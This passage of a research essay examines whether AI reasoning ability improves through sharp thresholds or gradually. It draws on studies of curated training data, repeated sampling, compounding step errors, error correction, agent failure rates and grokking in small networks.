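None of these studies varied the quality of practice in small steps, so they cannot locate a threshold or rule one out. A chess school could test for one by giving groups of beginners the same number of hours of practice and varying the share of mistakes a coach comments on, from none to all in steps of a fifth. Ngo's comparison of a coach and a player suggests that skill would rise gradually with that share. He said that the coach can tell the player what to practise, but that almost all the work happens during practice, as the player's intuitions adjust.

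### A thousand good examples

Researchers can control a machine's practice much more closely than a person's. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions with worked reasoning written by Google's Gemini. They picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to train an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Their main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students. Before training, the model solved 8 of the 30 questions from 2024. It solved 11 after training on a random thousand examples, 15 after training on the chosen thousand, and 16 after training on the whole collection, which took more than fifty times as much computation as training on the chosen thousand.

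So selecting the examples helped nearly as much as adding 58,000 more. The random thousand also helped, which suggests ordinary examples have some value, though three questions is weak evidence. The score for the whole collection does not show what the other examples would have achieved by themselves, because the collection includes the chosen thousand.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *LIMO* with 817 examples, which raised the same starting model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. (Their score for the starting model was well below the s1 team's, which shows how much results on a 30-question test can vary with how it is run.) When they instead trained the model on 100,000 solutions from a popular public collection, its score fell to 6.5%. None of the rules in the table allows for practice that makes a model worse, as poor practice did here.

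Results like these seem to fit the training-hours analogy, in which a learner with a vast amount of mediocre experience suddenly improves after a small amount of excellent practice. But the thousand examples worked only because of the earlier training. Alibaba had pre-trained the model on up to 18 trillion tokens, much of it ordinary text of uneven quality, and *LIMO* attributes most of the necessary knowledge to that stage. An older model of the same size did far worse after training on the same 817 examples. Nobody expects a network with no pre-training to learn as much from those examples as the pre-trained one did, as it should if the earlier hours counted for nothing.

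Predicting ordinary text may also be better practice than it looks. In his logged discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky argued that a system that predicts text about multiplication well must have learned to multiply internally. For the same reason, a system that fully predicted what people write about science would have to do science internally. Training would then begin with shallow patterns and require more depth as the easy predictions ran out. He meant this as a warning about what such a system might become, but it's also a reason to expect that more training on ordinary text would improve the quality of reasoning somewhat.

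Another limitation of the small curated sets is that their worked reasoning came from stronger models, which had already done the difficult learning. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. In 2021 Ngo suggested that people might make up for missing simulations by training another narrow system to help. Yudkowsky replied that if there are too few samples to train today's AI, there are also too few to train an AI that generates the samples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* is more optimistic. It defines progress in software as getting the same capability from less computing and less data, so rapid progress would need better data but not ever more of it. Better data now comes from improved internet text, from experts whom companies pay to demonstrate their work, and from environments in which a model practises by reinforcement learning.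 Only the last could keep improving once no human expert can show the model how to do better.

### More tries and longer thought

Quantity can also help when a system is being used, because the system can try the same problem many times. If each independent try has a chance *p* of success, the chance that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a hundred tries, that chance is about 63% when *p* is 0.01, but only about 0.01% when *p* is 0.000001. Reaching 63% in the second case takes about a million tries.

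Repeated sampling does not create a threshold in this formula. To raise the chance of success from 10% to 90%, *p* has to rise ninefold with a single try, but about 22-fold, from roughly 0.001 to 0.023, with a hundred tries. The extra tries make weaker systems useful and spread the improvement over a wider range of skill. The budget creates a practical threshold. A company that can pay for a hundred tries but not a million will get almost no successes from the weaker system, even though its success rate is above zero.

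*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help. On a set of real software faults, where automatic tests could identify the repairs that worked, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one try each and 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without such a check, Meta's Llama 3 models were still more likely to produce a right answer as the number of tries grew, but choosing an answer by vote, or by scoring with another model, improved little after about a hundred tries. An easy way to recognise success is therefore as important here as the number of attempts, and science often lacks one.

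Yudkowsky thought scientific work needs some very shallow steps, many middling ones and occasional very deep ones. If so, a small *p* might matter in science, because a system could be quick and reliable at nearly all the steps and still have a one-in-a-million chance at a deep one. Nobody knows in advance which tasks include such deep steps. Yudkowsky recalled that people had expected Go to need much deeper thought than it did. They had also expected driving to suit machine learning better than it did, but the last 0.1% of driving conditions were hard to handle with shallow techniques. Ngo predicted that mathematics, like Go, can be done shallowly, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was probably shallower than science. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This fits Ngo's prediction about difficulty but doesn't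 show how shallow the systems' thinking was.

Computation can be used to train a program or to let it think longer, and the tradeoff between the two can be measured. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. For every tenfold increase in training, a program needed about fifteen times less search during play to be as strong. A player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games, across most of the range between random and perfect play. Quality and quantity traded off smoothly, but Hex favors quantity because the program can simulate the game perfectly and every line of search ends in a clear win or loss.

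The trade-off between training and thinking was less favourable for language models when reasoning training began. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in thinking per question raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ten times as much of this training therefore brings the same benefit as about three times as much thinking. Ord also estimated that most of the improvement in the early reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, about thirty times longer in one example, and a smaller part from better answers at a fixed length. OpenAI had left the amounts off the horizontal axes, so he had to estimate the slopes from the images. The ratios describe the models of 2024 and 2025.

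Ord concluded that extra thinking gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. That seems slightly too strong, because the original models could not use the time well. He estimates that the first round of reinforcement learning added about 1% to the total cost of training, and afterwards a chain thirty times longer was worthwhile. The change looks like a discontinuity when plotted against training cost, but the trained model improves steadily as it thinks longer about each question. This case resembles the learner in the analogy more closely than the curated examples do, because a slight improvement in quality made much more quantity useful, with no sign that the earlier training had been wasted.

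### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

If training only helps a model find solutions it could already have found with many tries, good practice saves effort but does not extend the range of problems the model can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by comparing reinforcement-trained models with the base models they started from on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. A problem counted as solved if any try succeeded. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models solved more problems when both had many tries.

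A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model has a 30% chance of solving one and a 1% chance of solving the other. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%. With one try per problem, the average success rate rises from about 16% to 45%. With 256 tries, the base model averages 96% and the trained model only 51%, because training has nearly eliminated the approach that sometimes solved the harder problem. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning used by the trained models. In contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger teacher's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

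With many tries, their measure can count lucky guesses as successes. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a success only if another model also judged the reasoning to be right. The trained model then stayed ahead even with many tries. But lucky guesses are a poor explanation for the programming results, since a program has to pass its tests.

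Others argued that the training had been too short or badly arranged. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed at every try. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that a curriculum, which controls what a model practises and when, can take it beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum can help because many versions of reinforcement learning compare the successes and failures within a batch of tries at one problem, so the model learns nothing from a batch in which every try fails or every try succeeds. With 16 tries and a 1% chance of success on each, about 15% of batches contain a success. With a one-in-a-million chance, about one batch in 60,000 does.

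In one form of practice, most hours contribute nothing, but better practice can make them useful. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, gave a model the start of a worked solution and had it finish the rest, showing it less as it succeeded. A problem it could almost never solve from the beginning became a series of problems that were each just within reach. This supports the threshold model better than anything in the studies of violinists, though the cutoff depends on both the learner and the problem. Whether the gain also appears suddenly during training is a separate question.

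The findings of Yue and colleagues probably hold for many ordinary training runs, but they do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do. Evidence that some runs add something new is enough to count against such a limit, and *ProRL* provides fairly good evidence of that for the tasks it tested. Frequency also matters in practice, because a business would reasonably treat something a model does every second try as an ability, but not something it does once in a million tries.

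### Where the analogy fails

The quality of an hour of practice depends on the learner, so a single number can't fully describe it. Studying a grandmaster's games is excellent practice for a strong player and nearly useless for a child who has just learned how the pieces move. As the learner improves, practice that was worthless can become valuable, or the reverse. Progress could therefore speed up after a slow start even without a fixed quality threshold at 0.5 or anywhere else.

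Learners also differ in how much they get from the same hour of practice. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum post, argues that Einstein's brain formed a much deeper understanding than other physics professors' brains without needing three times as much training. If an AI developer finds a better learning method, the same data becomes better practice. The analogy with violin practice treats the learner as fixed, which is roughly true of a violinist over ten years but plainly false of AI over the same period. AI can also pass on what it learns by copying, so one good hour of practice may benefit a million copies, whereas every violinist has to learn from the beginning.

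A more serious problem is that training hours bear on how practice produces skill, whereas the dispute is mainly about how skill translates into practical capability. Even if many training hours were wasted, each gain in reasoning could still bring a proportionate gain in practical capability. Repeated sampling is closer to the dispute because *p* measures skill at a task, and there more tries make the rise in capability less abrupt.

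The analogy also assumes that the learner can practise the skill itself. That may not hold for a task Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed, which is to build a system that makes two strawberries identical down to the cells and puts them on a plate. Yudkowsky, who used this task to define a powerful AI, described the critical ability as inventing an engineering discipline without detailed simulations that take little compute. Nobody has built such a system, so there are no past hours of practice at it, good or poor. An AI would have to transfer the ability from other kinds of work, but the practice studies measured how people improved at the skill they practised.

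## Do long chains of reasoning steps create a threshold?

Deep reasoning takes many steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Suppose a task has *n* such steps, and a system gets each one right with probability *p*, its step accuracy. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all the steps right with probability *p*^*n*. On a task of 1,000 steps, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a success rate of 0.004%, while 0.999 gives 37% and 0.9999 gives 90%.

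Nobody in the 2021 chats supplied a mechanism for a sharp change, and this looks like that mechanism. A tester who checked only single steps would rate all three systems nearly perfect, yet the first hardly ever finishes the task and the third usually does.

### How wide is the climb from failure to success?

The rise looks abrupt partly because accuracy is a poor scale when every value is close to 100%. The three systems make one mistake in a hundred steps, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, so the best makes a hundred times fewer mistakes than the worst. If *q* is the error rate, 1 − *p*, then on a long task *p*^*n* is very close to exp(−*nq*), so the chance of success depends only on *nq*, the average number of mistakes per attempt. A system succeeds 10% of the time when that average is 2.3, and 90% of the time when it is 0.105. The error rate therefore has to fall about 22-fold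 to raise success from 10% to 90%, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million, although the longer task requires a far lower error rate to reach either level.

How long the climb takes depends on how fast error rates fall. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In this simple model, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, the error rate halves in the same time, and a 22-fold fall takes about 18 months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the fall takes more than two and a half years. Someone who tested only the 1,000-step task would see no successes for years and then a rapid rise that looked like a discontinuity. If they had also tested tasks of ten and fifty steps, they would have seen an ordinary trend and could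 have predicted roughly when the rise would come.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps a system can complete with success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At a success rate of 50%, a step accuracy of 0.9 gives about 7 steps, 0.99 gives 69 and 0.999 gives 693. They reach the correct and important conclusion that slowing gains in scores on short tests can coexist with exponential growth in the length of the tasks a system can finish. They also point to sharp growth beyond a step accuracy of about 80%, but that level isn't special, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps whether the accuracy starts at 80% or at 98%. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

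The forum essay *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* predicts that chains will lengthen gradually. Its rough guess is that the best models of its time could manage about four dependent steps, but it allows that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, in which case the number could reach 1,000 within two years. The step counts are invented, as the essay acknowledges, but going from 4 to 1,000 in two years takes eight doublings, or one every three months. Its example of a sudden jump would therefore be only slightly faster than a steady four-month doubling.

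Most real tasks can succeed despite a few mistakes, and this can narrow the range of error rates over which the success rate rises. Suppose a 1,000-step task succeeds as long as it contains no more than ten mistakes. The success rate then rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate per step falls by slightly more than half, from about 1.5% to 0.7%. If the task has 100,000 steps and still tolerates mistakes in 1% of them, a fall from about 1.04% to 0.96% is enough, because luck averages out over so many steps and nearly every attempt ends up on the same side of the limit. This is a real threshold that follows from arithmetic alone, but only if mistakes are independent. If a system sometimes misreads its instructions and then makes mistakes throughout the attempt, the range widens again.

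### What changes when a system can notice its mistakes?

*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* illustrates checking with a small puzzle. The task is to number seven cards in a circle so that four adjacent cards each have two neighbours with the same number as each other, and the other three have neighbours with different numbers. Most people can't see an answer immediately, but they can try all zeros, notice that too many cards have matching neighbours, try alternating zeros and ones, and arrive at 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. An early version of GPT-4 guessed, and got it wrong. After an update in June 2023, it wrote out a chain of reasoning but usually still failed, because one wrong step spoiled the chain. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's models checked their conclusions and went back to try again.

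Suppose a system always notices a wrong step and can attempt each step up to *k* times, independently. A step then fails only if every attempt fails, so its error rate drops from *q* to *q*^*k*. With three attempts, the success rate on a 1,000-step task rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate of a single attempt falls from about 13% to 4.7%. That is a 2.8-fold drop, the cube root of the 22-fold drop needed without retries. With *k* attempts, the required drop is 22^(1/*k*)-fold. If single-attempt error rates halved every four months, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about six months instead of 18.

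No system detects all of its mistakes. The next table is for a hypothetical system that gets 10% of its attempts at a step wrong and repeats each step until it detects no mistake.

| Share of mistakes noticed | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.002% |
| 99% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 89% |

Noticing nine mistakes out of ten is nearly useless here, because the missed ones still ruin the task. But the table does not prove a threshold. To raise success from 10% to 90%, the share of mistakes that the system misses has to fall about 22-fold, the same range as before. That share can fall less if the system also makes fewer mistakes, because success depends roughly on the product of the two rates. If both rates fall by the same factor, each needs to fall less than fivefold.

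A threshold is still plausible at the point where a system can notice its own errors, because a system that never checks its work gains nothing from a second attempt. Systems could also start checking their work quite suddenly, in a single round of training, even if they get better at it gradually.

Retries help much less when they repeat the same mistake. A bookkeeper who mistypes a figure will probably get it right the second time, but one who has misunderstood a tax rule will misapply it however often she redoes the entry. Suppose a system has such a misunderstanding on one step in a thousand. Its success rate on a 1,000-step task can't exceed 37%, even with unlimited attempts and perfect correction of every other mistake. For its success rate to rise from 10% to 90%, the share of steps it misunderstands must fall 22-fold. Retries therefore reduce the improvement needed for that rise when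 the errors are slips, but not when they come from a poor model of the problem, which are the errors that deeper reasoning should prevent.

### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a method that can correct a mistake without any system having to recognise it. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. At each step, they repeatedly asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for the next move and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of any other.

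In the worst case, every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer. Requiring a lead of *k* votes then picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). A larger required lead makes the right answer more likely if *p* is above one half and less likely if it is below. With a required lead of 20 votes, which takes about a hundred attempts per step, a system would go from finishing 10% of 1,000-step tasks to finishing 90% as its step accuracy rose from 57.5% to 61.3%. Of the mechanisms in this calculation, voting comes closest to the threshold Yudkowsky had in mind, though it has nothing to do with a deep core of reasoning.

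The system made every one of the million moves correctly. The model erred on roughly one short answer in a thousand, so without correction it would have made about a thousand mistakes. To keep the errors independent, Meyerson and colleagues threw out long or badly formatted answers. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong far more often, and when long and badly formatted answers were counted, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

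They had also told the model the winning strategy and the exact disk arrangement at every move. The result shows that a model can carry out a very long known plan through cheap, fallible steps, but the model did not have to find the plan or decide how to divide it into steps. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, majority voting lengthened the chains only slightly. One likely reason is that voting works best after every small step, because the chance that several attempts agree on a long sequence shrinks exponentially with its length.

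### When one mistake leads to another

The formula *p*^*n* applies only if a system is as accurate on its hundredth step as on its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, a model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

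Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation had grown long or because it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. When none of the earlier answers were wrong, the largest models stayed almost perfect for 100 turns. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy on turn 100 fell in both large and small models. They call this effect self-conditioning and suspect that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

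Self-conditioning matters only on tasks where a system could recover from a mistake, because on other tasks the first mistake has already ruined the attempt. Suppose each mistake causes *r* further mistakes on average. If *r* is 0.5, each original mistake leads to a total of two, including itself, and if *r* is 0.9, it leads to ten. Above 1, mistakes multiply for as long as the task lasts, like a nuclear chain reaction. A modest improvement that lowered *r* from 1.1 to 0.9 could therefore make long tasks feasible for the first time. No one has measured *r* in this experiment or shown that real systems pass through 1, but *r* would be worth measuring.

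Letting models reason before answering removed the influence of their earlier mistakes. With thinking switched on, Alibaba's Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided this influence without detecting the mistakes. Telling models to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns helped.

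Reasoning also lengthened the chain of steps a model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer immediately, but its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If each model's error rate were constant across steps, their accuracies per step would be about 99.95% and 99.99%, a difference that few short tests could detect. The change from V3 to R1 looks like a jump for a modest amount of extra training, but R1 also does far more computation per answer, and adding numbers from a list is much easier than planning.

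### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported a collapse that looked like the threshold seen from the other side. The authors, who worked at Apple, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder a little at a time:

- the Tower of Hanoi;
- a game in which two rows of checkers change places;
- stacks of blocks to rearrange;
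- a river that pairs of people must cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom.

On the easiest versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero, and close to that point the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they were well within their length limits. Giving the models the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

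Steady compounding of errors predicts much of the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a graph plotted by number of disks compresses an exponential increase in length. A system with a constant step accuracy of 0.99 would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. Compounding also explains why supplying the algorithm didn't help, if the models could already find the right procedure and made their mistakes in carrying it out. It does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, or why it failed on a river crossing of 11 moves though it nearly always solved a Hanoi puzzle of 31. Besides solution length, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) considers how locally each move changes the puzzle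 and how many moves are possible.

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. It raised three objections, one of them decisive. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs of people when the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. A second objection was that models may stop early because a full list of moves would be too long. At about ten tokens per move, the full Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. But some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short, so they may have stopped well before reaching the limit.

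Lawsen's third point was that several models could write a short program to solve 15 disks, although he ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether models could carry out a procedure by hand, and a program doesn't address that question. But it matters a great deal for practical capability, because it replaces 32,767 fallible moves with a few lines of reasoning and a reliable computer. Better reasoning may therefore greatly reduce the number of steps a task requires. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* points out that people do something similar with concepts, since a proof of a few lines can depend on hundreds of steps that earlier mathematicians packed into its terms. A new concept that shortens many tasks at once could raise capability abruptly even if step accuracy stayed the same.

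*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on fairer versions of two of the puzzles. Asking for the Hanoi moves a few at a time removed the problem of long answers, and the model still failed consistently at around eight disks. The paper took this as evidence of a weakness in reasoning. But eight disks take 255 moves however the answer is divided, and a system that errs once in a hundred moves would usually fail before the end. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

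Gemini succeeded on solvable river crossings with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few routes work and each must be followed exactly. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only ten trials of each version on one model, but the pattern makes sense. Finding one of very few routes requires search even when the crossing is short, while a long crossing with many workable routes mainly requires persistence. The dispute as a whole gives little support to a general limit on reasoning, and it shows that a task's length is a poor measure of how deeply a system must reason to complete it.

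### What one pass through a network cannot do

One qualitative difference does follow from mathematics. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. A longer problem means more input but no more layers. But some problems seem to require working through steps in order. For example, if someone swaps pairs among five cups hundreds of times, it is hard to say where each cup ended up without following the swaps in order.

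*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. Earlier work had shown that, in one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a manageable number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that tracking five cups through arbitrary shuffles lies outside this class. If precision is limited further, the transformer can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates.

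Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. Each written step becomes input for the next pass, so a network with few layers can do a long calculation by running many times. With *T* written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can. In experiments on shuffles, repeated squaring and the evaluation of logical circuits, written steps greatly raised accuracy, especially for networks with few layers.

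The theorem resembles Ruthenis's comparison with Turing-completeness and has the same weakness as evidence about practical capability. It shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and a hard problem may need an enormous number of steps. It also doesn't imply that a model without written steps will suddenly fail at some particular length, since adding layers lets it handle somewhat longer problems. Moving from immediate answers to written reasoning was a qualitative change, but developers made it years ago. Since then, the practical question has been how reliably models can carry out their written steps, and the arithmetic of compounding errors applies to that question.

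### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has timed skilled people on software and research tasks and given the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems that act in a series of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes are measured by how long the task takes a person. Under this model, the agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

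The model predicts that the time horizon at 80% success should be about a third of the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close given the noise. A constant failure rate also implies that the horizon at 99% success is about a seventieth of the horizon at 50%. If horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would take roughly four years to reach the current 50% horizon. Human success fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at repairing their mistakes.

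Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate seemed to fall as tasks went on for every AI model, and more steeply for people. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the claim that a constant rate was the best description. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's own, but its horizon at 99% success is one-twentieth as long. So we cannot tell from the existing data how far today's agents are from the reliability that much real work requires.

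Even the falling failure rate may be an illusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent fails at a constant rate on each kind. Nearly all the long tasks it completes will be easy ones, so its failure rate will seem to fall with length although it never changes within a task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like Hamilton's are compatible with a constant failure rate inside every task, or even a rising one. (AI assistants did much of the mathematics in this preprint, and Zhao checked it.)

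Repeated runs of the same task help separate these cases. For five leading models in METR's earlier data, Zhao found signs that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, as it would if errors accumulated. In the later data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. It also rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Long tasks may instead be harder for AI than one would expect from their human times.

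Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A given model must therefore nearly always solve or nearly always fail many of the tasks. This fits the worry about shared mistakes, since a model that nearly always fails a task will seldom succeed by starting again.

### Why the average looks smooth

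A test suite mixes tasks of many lengths, and each length becomes feasible at a different error rate. The table gives the success rate *p*^*n* for tasks of five lengths and the average for a suite with equal numbers of each.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
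| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% | 65% |
| 0.001% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 85% |

The columns for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps each rise from almost nothing to 90% within two rows, but the average rises by about 20 points with each tenfold fall in the error rate. The average would look just as steady if each task suddenly went from impossible to easy, provided the tasks did so at different times. A company with a single job of 1,000 steps would see a rapid change that does not show in the average.

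A threshold shared by all tasks would still show up in the average, even if the tasks varied in length. If one round of training taught a system to catch its own mistakes and cut its effective error rate from 1% to 0.01%, the average in the table would jump from 25% to 65%.

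## Do trained networks acquire reasoning abilities suddenly?

If a system learned to catch its own mistakes within a single round of training, it would improve at every long task at once. Nobody outside the leading developers can observe a frontier model closely enough to see whether it learns such skills gradually. But researchers can train small networks on simple problems thousands of times and record what happens.

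In one of the simplest problems, called sparse parity, a network receives a row of random bits, say 50 of them, and has to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. It is trained on rows and correct answers, but isn't told which three positions matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used this task because partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found two of the three positions still guesses right only half the time, since the third bit is as likely to be one as zero. Of the 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, only one does better than chance. Sparse parity therefore exactly fits the premise that a system lacking one necessary part fails as badly as a system lacking all of them.

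Most of the networks that Barak and colleagues trained showed no visible progress for a long time, and then their error fell quickly. Two results suggest that they weren't just searching at random until they found the answer. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of a million training runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

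Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and even at the start these adjustments differ slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. Each adjustment is too small to change the network's answers, but they add up. Barak and colleagues analyzed a simplified network that divides the bits into groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. With three groups, the weight *w* on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two relevant weights, which is *w*² if all three start equal. If they start at 1, then *w* = 1/(1 − *t*), where *t* is time as a fraction of the time at which *w* would become infinite under this equation. The table applies this to three groups of 101 bits, using a normal approximation for the effect of the irrelevant bits.

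| Time elapsed | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 93% |
| 97% | 33 | 99.9% |

Three quarters of the way through, the relevant weights have quadrupled, but accuracy has risen by only 1.5 percentage points. Barak and colleagues prove that with three or more relevant bits, as the groups get larger, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error rate of at least 49%. For ordinary networks, they suggest tracking the largest change in any single weight since training began. This number rises during the plateau and distinguishes a network learning the parity from one training on noise.

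That is hidden progress, meaning improvement inside a network that doesn't yet show in its measured performance. But the weight in the table grows faster the larger it gets, so even someone who could see inside the network would see a curve that bends upward. The plateau isn't inevitable, because for two of the network designs the error began to fall in a straight line from the outset. How sudden the learning looks therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the task.

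### Networks that memorise first and understand later

In the basic form of sparse parity, the network keeps getting new examples. When a network instead sees the same few examples repeatedly, it can learn them long before it succeeds on examples it hasn't seen. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic with some of the entries missing. One table was for division modulo 97, which is division on a clock with 97 hours. The network saw half the entries, with each number replaced by a symbol that didn't indicate its size. It got nearly all of these entries right within 1,000 training steps, but for about 100,000 steps it got hardly any of the missing ones right. It then began to improve on them, and was close to perfect by about a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

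The rise looks sudden in their graph of the run partly because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, a rise that begins near 100,000 steps and ends near a million would take up most of the graph's width. The delay also depends on the amount of training data. In another of their tasks, near the smallest amount of data that worked, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the typical time to success by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the network learned the entries left out of training at about the same time as those it trained on.

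*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) reverse-engineered one of these networks, which had learned addition modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network turned each number into an angle on a circle, added the two angles, and scored each possible answer by how well its own angle matched the result. On a single circle, an answer that is off by one scores almost as well as the right one. The network therefore used five circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, so that only the right answer matches well on all five.

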